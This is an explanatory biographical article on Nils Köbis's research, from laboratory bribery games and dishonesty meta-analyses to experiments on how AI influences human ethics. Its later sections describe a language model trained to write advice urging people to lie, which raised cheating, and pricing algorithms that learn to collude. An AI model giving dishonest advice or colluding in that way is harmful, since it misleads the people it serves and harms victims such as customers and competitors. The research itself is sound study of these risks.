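# Nils Köbis: from corruption research to the behavioral science of AI

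## Training and doctoral research on the psychology of corruption, 2007–2018

Nils Köbis is a German behavioral scientist who studies why people act dishonestly. His early experiments were on bribery, and his more recent ones are on artificial intelligence (AI). His best-known work is on how honestly people behave when a machine advises them or carries out a task for them. According to his profile at RC Trust, a research center for trustworthy data science in Germany's Ruhr region, he holds the chair of Human Understanding of Algorithms and Machines at the University of Duisburg-Essen.

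Köbis studied psychology at the University of Münster from 2007 to 2010, then moved to VU Amsterdam for a two-year research master's in social psychology, which he finished cum laude. He stayed for a doctorate. His CV, published by RC Trust, lists a talent grant of €168,735 from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) for September 2012 to September 2016. Paul van Lange supervised the thesis, *The Social Psychology of Corruption* (2018), with Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Francesca Righetti as co-supervisors. VU Amsterdam awarded the degree on 16 February 2018, again cum laude, a distinction for the top 10 percent. By then Köbis had been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam for more than a year and had co-founded the Interdisciplinary Corruption Research Network.

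Köbis came to the subject by accident. In a 2022 interview with the BJKS Podcast, he recalled inventing economic games with a colleague for a class on social dilemmas, situations where the choice that benefits each individual harms the group. The colleague remarked that a three-player game they had come up with looked like bribery. A grant application followed. Social psychologists had written little about corruption at the time, so Köbis read more work from other fields, including economics, than from his own.

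### Corruption, norms and how to study them in a laboratory

Corruption is usually defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, but it is hard to say exactly what counts. *We Need to Talk About Corruption in Health Systems* points out that the United Nations Convention against Corruption avoids this problem by listing corrupt practices without defining the term. In *Who Doesn't?*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2015) took a definition from management research for their first experiments, which in practice studied bribery. It defines corruption as the misuse of an organizational position for personal or organizational gain, where "misuse" means a departure from accepted societal norms.

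Bribery is difficult to observe. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* stresses that it takes two cooperating parties, unlike fraud that one person commits alone. Both parties have reason to keep quiet. Köbis told the online magazine Broadly that "there is always a victim of corruption", for instance an honest company that bid for the same contract, but that the victim may never learn of it. Court records therefore cover only the cases that came to light, and surveys on bribery ask people to confess to a crime.

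Experimenters get around this by creating a small situation with the same temptations. In an incentivized experiment, participants' choices determine real payments, so they can earn more by being dishonest. In the simplest version, the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives, say, one euro per dot. Anyone who rolls a two and reports a six gains four euros at no risk. The experimenter cannot tell who lied, but knows what to expect if everyone is honest. Out of 600 people, about 100 should roll a six, and the average payment should be €3.50. Suppose 250 report a six. If every liar reports a six, then about 150 of the 500 people who rolled a lower number have lied, or 30 percent. If those liars are spread evenly across the lower numbers, the average payment rises to €4.25.

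The die-roll task measures lying by one person who has no power and needs no accomplice. A bribery game also requires an official with something to give and someone who loses out if it goes to the wrong person.

The other piece of background is the distinction between injunctive norms, which are beliefs about how acceptable a behavior is, and descriptive norms, which are beliefs about how common it is. In *The Taxi Driver Paradox*, a post for an anti-corruption blog, Köbis explains the difference with an experience from his travels. When he asked taxi drivers to name the biggest problem in their society, they most often said corruption. On several occasions, the same driver then bribed a traffic policeman to avoid a ticket. The driver believed that bribery was wrong (an injunctive norm) but also that everybody pays (a descriptive norm).

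Suppose a driver facing a €100 fine can offer the officer a €20 bribe, but faces an extra €400 penalty if the officer refuses it. The bribe saves €80 if accepted, so offering it pays only when the chance of acceptance is above five in six. A driver will put the chance that high if he thinks bribery is everywhere, but not if he thinks it is rare. Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling, because people offer bribes where they expect bribery. Köbis and colleagues concentrated on descriptive norms, or beliefs about how common corruption is, partly because people in the same society differ widely in these beliefs, while nearly all of them agree that corruption is wrong. They also chose them because beliefs about how common corruption is are easier to change than beliefs about whether it is wrong.

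### Individual and interpersonal corruption

The theoretical part of Köbis's doctoral work is an article listed in his CV as "Corruption Dilemmas". In *Prospection in individual and interpersonal corruption dilemmas*, Köbis, Van Prooijen and colleagues (2016) divide corrupt acts by the number of people they require. An official who embezzles acts alone and weighs personal gain against the harm to everyone else, which is an ordinary social dilemma. An official who takes a bribe must also consider the interests of the person paying it. Köbis and his colleagues call this a nested social dilemma, because the two partners cooperate at the expense of the larger group.

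The distinction matters because different psychological factors are involved. Self-control, guilt and the weighing of costs and benefits shape the individual's decision. Bribery also depends on social norms and trust. An official could take the money and still award the contract fairly, and the briber could hardly go to court over it. Trust therefore makes bribery easier, although most research on cooperation treats it as a good thing.

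The article proposes a framework but does not test it. The framework is also useful for judging the experiments, most of which left out the partner. In the 2015 game, the official is built into the rules, and an invitation always secures the promised advantage. Participants are tempted to gain at a rival's expense, but they don't have to worry about whether the official will keep the bargain.

### "Who Doesn't?": a game of bribery

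Two players compete for a prize of 120 credits, and the official hands it to the higher bidder. In each of five rounds both competitors receive 50 credits, bid anything from 0 to 50 in steps of ten, and keep whatever they do not bid. Equal bids split the prize. If both bid all they have, each ends the round with 60 credits, and neither can do better alone: a player who drops to 40 loses the prize and is left with 10. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. (Köbis and colleagues also describe the full bid as the best reply to anything the rival does. By their own payoff table this is wrong, since against a bid of 30 a player earns 130 credits by bidding 40 and only 120 by bidding 50. The slip does no damage to the design.)

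Fair competition thus tends to produce a tie in every round, and bribery works by winning those ties. In the game's story, the participant is the chief executive of a construction company that wants a bridge contract. The executive may invite the Minister to a company banquet, which wins half of all tied rounds. An executive who does so may then invite the Minister on a private vacation at the company's expense, which wins every tie. The rival cannot bribe. Over five rounds of full bids, an honest executive and the rival collect 300 credits each. With the vacation, the executive collects 600, before the cost of the invitations, and the rival gets nothing.

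The researchers did not ask participants outright to pay a bribe, because people might have refused just to look good. Participants still recognized the bribe, rating inviting the Minister as more corrupt than not inviting him in all three studies.

The first two studies only measured the norm. In Study 1, 66 students first estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many people would invite a public official on a private vacation to secure business advantages. In the game that followed, 42 invited the Minister to the banquet, and 22 of those also offered the vacation. With each standard deviation increase in a student's estimate, the odds of the banquet invitation rose by a factor of 1.86 and those of the vacation invitation by 1.89. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, 42 to 24 for the banquet, so a factor of 1.86 corresponds very roughly to a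 rise from 64 to 76 percent. Students' beliefs about this particular kind of bribe predicted their invitations, but their answers to a general questionnaire about misconduct at work, with items such as copying company software, did not.

Asking about the norm before the game might have prompted people to act on their answer. In Study 2 the researchers therefore asked 119 students about it after the game, and dropped the banquet so that everyone faced the choice about the vacation directly. The association was much stronger, with the factor rising to 4.16, but it was harder to interpret, because someone who has just bribed a minister in the game has a motive to believe that most people would. The researchers also reworded the question to ask how many people had chosen the invitation in the game.

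Only Study 3 manipulated the norm, so only it could test cause and effect. The researchers recruited 259 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and shortened the game to one round. Just before deciding, one group read "Almost nobody invites the Minister", another read "Almost everybody invites the Minister", and a third read no message. The odds of bribing were 2.3 times lower in the "almost nobody" group than in the group without a message.

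The opposite message shifted beliefs but not behavior. On a six-point scale of how many people bribe, the average was 2.57 after "almost nobody", 4.03 with no message and 4.74 after "almost everybody", yet the last two groups bribed about equally often. Köbis and colleagues suggest that participants already thought bribery was common, which left little room for the message to work. That is plausible, but it means the experiment supports only the claim that telling people bribery is rare reduced it, which is narrower than "norms drive corruption". Some participants may also take a sentence shown right before a choice as a hint about what the experimenter hopes to see. Köbis and colleagues call the manipulation "rather explicit" and recommend subtler ones.

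These three studies were not incentivized experiments in the strict sense, although the next set partly was. According to the 2015 article, students received course credit or two euros and online participants received one dollar, regardless of what they did in the game. This contradicts Köbis's blog post, in which he writes that the game's costs and benefits affected participants' actual rewards.

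### Slippery slope or steep cliff

According to a familiar account, serious corruption grows out of small favors, with each step making the next seem normal until a person does something once unthinkable. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) tested this slippery-slope idea, which had wide appeal but very little evidence behind it. The two-step version of their game already provided most of what they needed for the test.

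In the first of four experiments 86 students played the executive, and chance decided which route to the vacation they got. On the gradual route they could first invite the official to the banquet, for a partial advantage, and later raise this to a full advantage with the vacation. On the abrupt route the vacation was on offer from the start. The total cost was the same either way, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, the publishing society's account of the work. If the slope theory were right, the banquet should have eased people toward the vacation. The reverse happened. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher on the abrupt route, a figure that the journalist Tom Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, quotes from the article. (That is a ratio of odds,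 and does not mean that 4.82 times as many people bribed.)

The second experiment used a larger online sample and added a condition in which the second corrupt act was milder than the first. In the third, players earned real money in proportion to their winning bids. The fourth raised the stakes and had participants play every role, including the rival and the official, which a computer program had played earlier. Only this version came close to the nested dilemma described in the theory article. The abrupt route produced more severe bribery each time.

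The researchers held the size of the payoffs constant, so it cannot explain the difference. People on the abrupt route also recognized that they were doing wrong; participants in all four experiments rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery or none. Köbis and his coauthors favor an explanation based on the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. In their view, each corrupt act threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so one large act, which they can dismiss as an exception, may be easier to live with than two in a row. In the Scientific American article *Leaping into Corruption*, Köbis, Van Lange and the psychologist Daniel Yudkin also consider a feeling of finally getting what one deserves, and concede that the reason for the effect "remains to be determined".

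Part of the answer may simply be that a route with two steps gives people two chances to stop. In Study 1 of the 2015 article, which used the gradual route, 24 of 66 students declined the banquet and so never saw the vacation offer, and another 20 stopped after the banquet. This fits the self-image account, since each new decision is another occasion to feel uncomfortable, but it fits equally well with some people being content with a small advantage.

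The larger reservation is that the steps in the game follow each other within one sitting. Köbis said in the Association for Psychological Science account that people may resist repeated corruption "especially when the decisions appear in rapid succession". Outside the lab, a slide into corruption may take years, during which colleagues change, habits form and memories of the first favor fade. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites 2015 work by Welsh and colleagues as finding that people switch off their moral standards more easily when change is gradual than when it is abrupt. The 2017 article claims only that serious corruption "sometimes" begins abruptly, which refutes the view that it must start small but leaves open how often it does.

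### From the game to real bribery

Köbis and colleagues themselves questioned in 2015 how much this research reveals about real officials and contracts. They acknowledged that having participants only imagine a corrupt situation limits how far the findings generalize, but argued that the alternatives are poor because bribery is illegal and people hide it. They asked for later studies with rewards, punishment and more diverse samples. The 2017 experiments added rewards but deliberately left out punishment. Köbis defends this choice in his blog post, arguing that in many places corrupt people do act with impunity. The games are much less informative about places where corrupt people risk prison.

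The games are best suited to comparing groups. Because participants are randomly assigned, a difference between two groups can be attributed to the one thing the researchers changed, such as adding a sentence about the norm or offering a small bribe before the large one. The games are a poor guide to how many people would bribe. The level of bribery was higher in the 2015 online study than in the two laboratory studies, and the researchers' best guess was that people felt more anonymous online. A level that varies this much between the laboratory and home should not be used to predict bribery in a ministry.

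Some evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the norm studies. In *Exploring the path to corruption*, people who had engaged in corruption most often explained bribery by saying that it was common practice. But they gave this reason afterwards, so, as in Study 2, the belief that "everybody does it" may have been either a motive or an excuse. Separating the two requires changing the belief first and then observing what people do outside a university, which Köbis tried with posters in his postdoctoral years.

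## Postdoctoral research on dishonesty in Amsterdam and the first AI studies, 2016–2020

In September 2016, before finishing his doctorate, Köbis joined CREED, the center for experimental economics at the University of Amsterdam. He spent four years there on a project called "Collaborative Roots of Corruption", working mainly with Shaul Shalvi, who runs experiments on unethical behavior, and Ivan Soraperra. He left for Berlin in September 2020, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Curriculum Vitae* page.

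### Posters against bribery in South Africa

In the doctoral experiments, reading that almost nobody bribes had made people less likely to bribe in an online game. Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022) tested a similar message in *Social norms of corruption in the field*, set in Manguzi, a town in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. In July 2018 a research assistant put up 20 posters that read "Less and less people from KwaZulu-Natal pay bribes", a claim supported by national surveys. The researchers advertised a trend because stating the percentage of people who pay bribes can backfire if it is higher than readers expected.

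Another assistant ran a mobile laboratory in the town, where 311 residents took part, 124 of them while the posters were up and 187 in the weeks before or about a month after. They played a bribery game for real money in groups of ten, half playing citizens and half playing public officials. Each citizen wanted a license worth 35 rand and could either pay the regular fee of 15 rand or offer the official a bribe of 10. An official who accepted earned 10 rand on top of a 20-rand wage, but every completed bribe cost each of the ten players 2 rand. Everyone ended up with 20 rand if nobody bribed, whereas if every citizen paid a bribe, the officials still got 20 but the citizens got only 15.

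A citizen who pays the fee keeps 20 rand, before subtracting the cost of other people's bribes. A successful bribe leaves the citizen with 23 rand, and a rejected one leaves only 15, because the citizen then owes the fee plus a 5-rand penalty. Offering a bribe earns more on average than paying the fee only if the chance of acceptance is above five in eight. The official always earns 8 rand more by accepting a bribe than by refusing it.

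While the posters were up, participants thought bribery was less common, but they did not find it any less acceptable than before; about two-thirds already considered it inappropriate. The posters' effect on behavior was weaker. Fewer participants accepted bribes in the role of official, but this difference was only borderline significant (p = .062) until the researchers adjusted for background characteristics such as age and education (p < .001). The drop in bribe offers was not statistically significant. Beliefs and behavior later returned to their earlier levels.

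It is odd that the effect showed up among officials, because they gain from a bribe however common bribery is. If the message worked by changing people's calculations, it should have discouraged citizens, whose profit depends on how likely the official is to accept. The posters may have made taking a bribe feel less normal, or participants may have guessed from them what the researchers hoped to see, since one hung at the entrance to the laboratory building. The study also compared weeks and did not randomly assign individuals to see a poster, so anything else that changed in Manguzi that week could have contributed.

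Some participants in the study also cheated. To measure beliefs about bribery, the researchers paid participants whose answers matched those of another randomly chosen participant. Office colleagues worked out the most profitable answer in advance, and on the first day of the poster week 21 of 24 participants gave it. Köbis and colleagues adjusted for that day in their analysis but could not rule out coordination on other days.

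### Anti-bribery policies in a company

Companies usually try to prevent bribery by writing a policy and sending it to their employees. In *Is Less More?*, Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025) tested whether such policies work and whether shorter ones work better. They randomly assigned 1,235 employees of an international technology company to four groups, one of which received a traditional 19-page policy in legal language. The employees then answered questions about the rules and about what they thought was normal in the company, and played a bribery game for money.

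No version of the policy improved employees' knowledge of the rules or reduced bribery compared with the control group, and the shorter formats did no better than the long one. *Is Less More?* reports that employees' beliefs about the norm did predict their behavior. This fits the poster study, but it is weaker evidence than the result on policies, because the researchers assigned the policies at random but only measured the beliefs. Cause and effect are therefore as unclear as in the first two norm studies of Köbis's doctorate. The experiment also tested only the effect of reading a document once, so it doesn't show whether training or enforcement would do more.

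### Lying with a partner

The Amsterdam project studied how accomplices influence each other, whereas most of the doctoral games had no real accomplice. In a game that Ori Weisel and Shalvi introduced in 2015, one player rolls a die in private and reports a number. The second player hears that number, then also rolls in private and reports. If the two reports match, each player receives that amount in euros. Otherwise, both get nothing. Honest pairs would match one time in six.

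*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of experiments using this game and 20 other tasks. It covers 34 manuscripts, 123 experimental conditions and 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. On a scale where 0 percent is honest reporting and 100 percent is the most profitable lie possible, groups averaged 35.6 percent. None of the tasks included a punishment for lying, so people who cared only about money should have scored 100 percent.

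In the two-player die game, the second player reported a match 52 percent of the time. Pairs reported double sixes, the highest-paying result, in 27.6 percent of rounds, compared with the 2.8 percent expected from honest pairs.

Partners also behaved alike. About 18 percent of the players who reported first claimed a six in every round. Of the people paired with them, 68 percent reported a match every time, compared with 26 percent of those paired with someone else. Leib and colleagues take this as evidence that dishonesty spreads between partners. Part of the explanation may be financial, though, because matching a six earns €6 and matching a one earns only €1, so honesty costs more when a partner always claims a six. Lying also increased over the rounds. This looks more like a slippery slope than the steep cliff of Köbis's 2017 experiments, perhaps because two people can encourage each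 other step by step.

Groups lied an average of 17.5 percentage points less when the money came from another participant or a charity than when it came from the experimenters' budget. However, while the reduction was large in tasks where group members reported at the same time, it was not significant where they decided together or one after another.

The setting also made a large difference. Groups scored 46.5 percent in laboratories and 12.7 percent in field studies, which mostly used the same kinds of tasks outside the laboratory. This may be because laboratory participants sign up, often to earn money, whereas researchers approach people in the field. Whatever the reason, the laboratory figures probably overstate how much an average group of colleagues would lie.

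In an article for Scientific American, lead author Margarita Leib drew on the findings to suggest that managers crack down on even small deceptions before they spread, and that organizations forgive whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing. Both suggestions are sensible, but the meta-analysis excluded every experiment that punished lying, so it cannot show whether a crackdown works.

### Is honesty or dishonesty the first impulse?

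An earlier meta-analysis also dealt with victims. Psychologists disagree about what people do when they can profit from a lie and have no time to think. Some hold that the truth comes to mind first and lying takes effort, others that people are tempted at once and need self-control to stay honest. In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), Köbis, Shalvi, Bruno Verschuere and two other colleagues collected experiments that had pushed people to rely on intuition, for example by rushing them, tiring them out or making them memorize a long number.

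The researchers used 73 studies with 12,711 participants to examine whether more people lied, and 50 studies with 6,473 participants to examine whether people told bigger lies. Their main idea was that the answer depends on who gets hurt. Most studies had an abstract victim, typically the research budget, while the rest had a concrete one, such as another participant.

| | Abstract victim | Concrete victim |
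|---|---|---|
| Effect of intuition on how many people lie (log odds ratio) | 0.38 (57 studies) | −0.04 (16 studies) |
| Effect of intuition on how much people lie (Hedges's g) | 0.26 (45 studies) | −0.08 (5 studies) |

A log odds ratio of 0.38 means the odds of lying were 46 percent higher when people relied on intuition. If 30 percent of people would lie after thinking it over, about 38 percent would lie on impulse. Hedges's g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.26 is a small effect. Neither figure for concrete victims differs significantly from zero. Köbis and his coauthors suggest that in these cases an impulse to be kind cancels out the impulse to cheat.

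Few studies had a concrete victim, and the tests comparing the two kinds of victim were borderline (p = .052 and p = .047). The contrast was sharper in the seven most precise studies, where intuition increased lying to abstract victims and reduced lying to concrete ones. But one researcher, Valerio Capraro, led the work behind all four concrete-victim studies in that group. The analysis of bigger lies also showed signs of publication bias, with the odds of publication 5.3 times higher for studies with significant results.

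Verschuere later helped test the idea directly. In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 764 people in China roll a die on their phones and report the result for money. Some had 13 seconds for the whole task, and others had no limit. Some were told that their earnings would come out of another participant's share, while the rest had no such victim.

| | Time pressure | No time limit |
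|---|---|---|
| Concrete victim | 30.9% cheated | 29.3% cheated |
| Abstract victim | 23.0% cheated | 20.4% cheated |

Time pressure made no significant difference with either kind of victim. People cheated more when another participant stood to lose, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Cheng and colleagues also question the evidence behind the 2019 article. By the article's own count, 41 of its 73 studies tried to exhaust people's self-control or to prime them with certain ideas. Attempts to repeat experiments of this kind have often failed.

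The new experiment also has weaknesses. People without a time limit took only 14 seconds on average, compared with 10 for those with one, so the time pressure was mild. Participants may also have suspected, correctly, that the software recorded their real roll. Still, the researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analysis in advance, and designed it for exactly this question. The explanation based on concrete victims remains a hypothesis without solid support.

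### A network and a podcast

Economists, political scientists and psychologists who study corruption often know little of each other's work. Köbis co-founded the Interdisciplinary Corruption Research Network to bring them together. The CV published by RC Trust dates the founding to July 2016 in one place and 2015 in another. The network held its first forum in Amsterdam in June 2016, then met annually in Paris, Gothenburg and Kyiv. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime contributed €50,000 to the Paris meeting, whose theme was how to define corruption.

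He also started KickBack, a podcast on corruption, with Matthew Stephenson of Harvard Law School and the communication scientist Christopher Starke. It is a joint project of the network and the Global Anticorruption Blog, which also published his post about taxi drivers. In one episode he interviewed Shalvi about how the study of dishonesty had moved from individuals to groups. Starke became a regular coauthor, and some of their later work was about using AI against corruption.

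### First experiments with AI

Köbis was interested in machines before he came to CREED. In 2015 he was on the team "Moralities of Intelligent Machines", which came second among 140 initial entries in the Helsinki Challenge, a competition at the University of Helsinki. His own first AI experiments came later and were again incentivized.

One of the first AI studies grew out of a master's thesis by Luca Mossink, which won a University of Amsterdam prize. Köbis and Mossink used GPT-2, a 2019 program from OpenAI that continues whatever text it receives. They gave it the opening lines of human-written poems and compared its versions with the originals in two experiments with 830 participants in total. Participants chose the poem they preferred and earned money for correctly guessing which one a human had written.

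Participants could tell GPT-2's poems from human ones when the researchers chose the machine's poems at random, but could not do so reliably when people had first selected the best of them. Participants slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew which ones came from a machine.

In the other experiment, *Fooled Twice* (2021), Köbis, Barbora Doležalová and Soraperra showed 210 people a mix of authentic videos and deepfakes, which are videos that AI has manipulated to look real, and asked them to tell which was which. Participants could not do so reliably. Neither stressing the dangers of deepfakes beforehand nor paying for correct answers helped, which suggests that the problem was ability more than effort. When participants made mistakes, they tended to take fakes for real videos, and they overestimated their ability to spot deepfakes.

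AI systems have since far surpassed the ones in both studies. GPT-2 needed a person to choose its best poem, and today's language models write far better without that help, so the finding that people could spot a randomly chosen machine poem is out of date. The deepfake finding is still relevant because fakes have become more convincing, and people who could not reliably recognize the old ones have little reason to trust their ability to recognize new ones.

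## Berlin: how machines influence human ethics, 2020–2023

Köbis joined the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin in September 2020. The center studies how people and intelligent machines affect each other. He had run only a few experiments with AI before then, but it soon became his main subject. He worked on the project "Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence". According to his CV at RC Trust, he started as a postdoctoral fellow, became a research scientist in September 2021, and became a senior research scientist a year later.

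The collaborators who shaped Köbis's work in these years were Iyad Rahwan, the computer scientist who heads the center, and Jean-François Bonnefon, a psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics. Both had co-written a 2019 Nature article on what they called "machine behavior". Köbis applied this approach in experiments that observed what people do when they face the real output of an algorithm. Much of the earlier research had asked people about machines in imagined situations. Many had said they did not want machines making moral decisions, but people who say this may still take a machine's advice when they gain from it.

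### Four ways a machine can corrupt

In June 2021 Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan published *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a review article in Nature Human Behaviour. Researchers knew a lot about how people corrupt each other but little about how machines corrupt people, so the three sorted the human evidence by the role the corrupting person plays and asked how well a machine could fill each role.

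A machine can act as a role model whose unethical behavior people copy. An online trader, for instance, might copy the manipulative strategy of a trading algorithm. The studies available in 2021 suggested that adults conform to machines less than to other people, though children may be easier to influence. A machine can also act as an advisor that recommends wrongdoing. For example, software that analyzes recorded sales calls might find that misleading customers raises sales, and suggest that the staff do so.

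A partner takes part, as when a student and a text generator write an essay together that the student hands in as original work. A delegate acts on someone's behalf. For example, a shop owner who lets an algorithm set prices may end up colluding with competitors because their pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high.

Köbis and his coauthors worried more about machines as partners and delegates than as role models and advisors, because partners and delegates let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves. They thought that machine role models and advisors did not yet corrupt people more effectively than humans do, but added that a machine with a weak influence on each person can still do a lot of harm if it reaches millions.

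Delegating to a machine combines most of the conditions that make dishonesty easy. A shop owner only has to set a goal, such as higher profit, and never has to learn how the software reaches it. The owner doesn't see the victims and can easily plead ignorance because the system is opaque. A human accomplice offers some of the same cover, but software can work on a far larger scale and leave fewer traces.

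This ranking was mostly a forecast. The case against AI delegates relied heavily on experiments with human ones, and the three described much of what they wrote about machine partners as speculation. Köbis began testing the delegate role in Berlin and published the experiments after moving to Duisburg. Researchers still use the framework, but some doubt that psychology is the only thing to study. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites the partner and delegate roles, then models a different mechanism, in which people's preferences stay fixed and AI changes what they can do and what they gain from it.

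### Dishonest advice from a machine

Köbis had direct evidence about one of these roles, the advisor. With Margarita Leib, Rainer Michael Rilke, Marloes Hagens and Bernd Irlenbusch, he tested twice whether people lie more when an AI system encourages them to. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) used GPT-2 and the two-player die game from the Amsterdam project. The final article, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), reported new data collected with a newer model and the ordinary die-roll task.

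They first paid 367 people to write advice for someone about to do the task. Half of the job descriptions offered the writer £3 if the reader reported the true roll, and the other half offered £3 if the reader reported a six. The writers could not use numbers or mention their bonus. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a free model from the group EleutherAI, separately on the honest and the dishonest texts to produce new advice of each kind.

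Two coders who did not know the purpose of the study checked samples of all the texts for coherence and clarity. GPT-J's texts passed 79 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for honest human texts and 65 percent for dishonest ones. The researchers then picked 20 passing texts of each kind, 80 in total.

In the main experiment, 1,817 people recruited online did the die-roll task for £0.50 per dot, though only one in ten was paid. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups. One group got no advice, and the other eight covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or AI author, and known or unknown source. Participants who did not know the source read that it was equally likely to be a human or an AI.

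| Advice (source unknown) | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| Honest, written by AI | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Honest, written by a person | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, written by AI | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, written by a person | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| *Expected if everyone is honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

Dishonest advice increased lying, with no significant difference between advice written by a person and advice written by GPT-J. The earlier experiment had shown the same pattern, with the average rising from 4.22 without advice to 4.99 after dishonest AI advice. The result is more convincing because it appeared with two models and two versions of the task. The effect also persisted when the researchers changed the writers' bonus so that it rose with the reader's earnings, although for AI advice from an unknown source it was only borderline significant (p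 = .066).

Advice to be honest had no effect, even though there was dishonesty to reduce. Without advice, people averaged 3.99, well above the 3.50 expected from honest reports. Leib and colleagues regard advice as a source of justification. People want the money but also want to think well of themselves, and it is easier to have both when someone else encourages them to lie. On this account, advice to be honest offers little to people who are tempted and is unnecessary for those who already meant to tell the truth.

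Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated lying about the roll as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 versus 28 on a scale from 0 to 100), and also as more common and more acceptable. But they gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have been excusing what they had just done.

The pattern is the reverse of the one in Köbis's 2015 norm experiment, where reading that almost nobody bribes reduced bribery and the opposite message had no effect. The results may differ because the 2015 messages described what other people do, whereas the advice urged people to act in a certain way. However, the two experiments differ in too many other respects to be sure.

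The researchers also found that telling people the advice came from a machine, as the European Union was then planning to require of chatbots, did not weaken the effect of dishonest advice. After dishonest AI advice, people who knew the source reported 4.62 on average, and those who didn't know it reported 4.60. Participants also shifted no more responsibility onto an AI advisor than onto a human one.

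This is good evidence that a label alone does not protect people from bad advice. However, the participants who did not know the source had been told that it might well be AI. The experiment therefore did not include anyone who mistook a machine's advice for a human's, which is the situation that disclosure rules are mainly meant to prevent.

GPT-J dates from 2021 and has six billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It is several generations behind the systems people use in late 2026. Those can hold a conversation, answer objections and tailor their advice to the person, so their dishonest advice could be more persuasive than one short text. But developers train today's assistants to avoid giving harmful advice. The experiment tested what people do after reading dishonest advice and did not measure how often an AI system would give it.

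### The "15 percent" headline

Some press coverage has since presented this study as new, claiming that AI makes people "15% more likely to lie". The figure appears in BlueSky Education's press release, *Artificial intelligence increases dishonesty in people by 15%*, and in Kaye's *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns*, which repeats it and gets the study's title wrong. But the release describes the same die-roll task, names the journal that published the 2023 article, and quotes Irlenbusch in words from that article's final sentence. It omits Hagens and Köbis's co-first author, Leib.

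The 15 percent figure is real, but the headline misinterprets it. It is the increase in the average reported number, from 3.99 to 4.60. Honest people would average 3.50, so the part that reflects lying more than doubled, from 0.49 to 1.10. On the 0-to-100 scale from the meta-analysis of group dishonesty, this is a rise from about 20 to 44 percent, so "15 percent" understates the effect.

### An algorithm that detects lies

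Machines can also advise people on whether others are lying. People are usually reluctant to accuse someone of lying, partly because they are bad at spotting lies and a false accusation hurts both the accuser and the accused. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, including Köbis, Rahwan and Bonnefon, tested whether an algorithm would weaken this reluctance. They collected the data in 2022 and 2023.

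The researchers first asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false one. After removing unusable answers, they had 1,536 statements, which they used to train a lie detector based on BERT, an open-source language model from Google. It classified 67 percent of statements correctly, recognizing 81 percent of the lies but labeling 47 percent of the true statements as lies.

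Another 2,040 people then each judged one statement and earned £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus. A quarter had no algorithm, a quarter automatically saw its prediction, and a quarter could buy the prediction for £0.05. The remaining quarter could ask to buy it, but the researchers then told them it was unavailable. The researchers used this last group to check whether people who want a lie detector are more inclined to accuse in the first place, and found no clear sign that they are.

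The article reports percentages. Converted into numbers of people, they show how many accusations were right.

| 510 judges in each group | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 (19%) | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the prediction | 155 (30%) | 94 | 61 |
| Prediction for sale | 162 (32%) | 83 | 79 |

The lie-detection algorithm made people more willing to accuse others of lying. Only 31 percent of those who could buy its prediction did so, but 85 percent of these buyers made an accusation when the algorithm predicted a lie. Among people shown that prediction without asking for it, 40 percent made an accusation. Von Schenk and colleagues warn that widespread lie detection could lead to many more accusations and leave it unclear who is accountable for them.

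The table can be read more favorably, at least for the group in which everyone saw the prediction. Its members made 57 more accusations than the group without an algorithm, and nearly all of the increase came from correct accusations. But this result depends heavily on how common lies are. If only 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, the same algorithm would flag about 81 of them along with 424 of the 900 true statements, so more than four in five of its warnings would be wrong. People who trusted it as much as the buyers did would then accuse many honest people.

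### AI for and against corruption

False accusations are also one of the problems with using AI against corruption, which Köbis wrote about with Christopher Starke, his colleague from the KickBack podcast. They examined how officials can abuse AI and how others can use it to catch corrupt officials.

In *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence*, a working paper for the anti-corruption organization Transparency International, Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022) argue that people in power can design, manipulate or apply AI systems corruptly. (Köbis's CV dates the paper to 2021, but it appeared in 2022.) *Bribes for bias*, the organization's blog post about the paper, defines "corrupt AI" as the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. This definition excludes systems that are unfair by accident. Transparency International's working paper *Addressing Corrupt Uses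 of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a manipulated system that steers public money toward certain regions or groups of voters.

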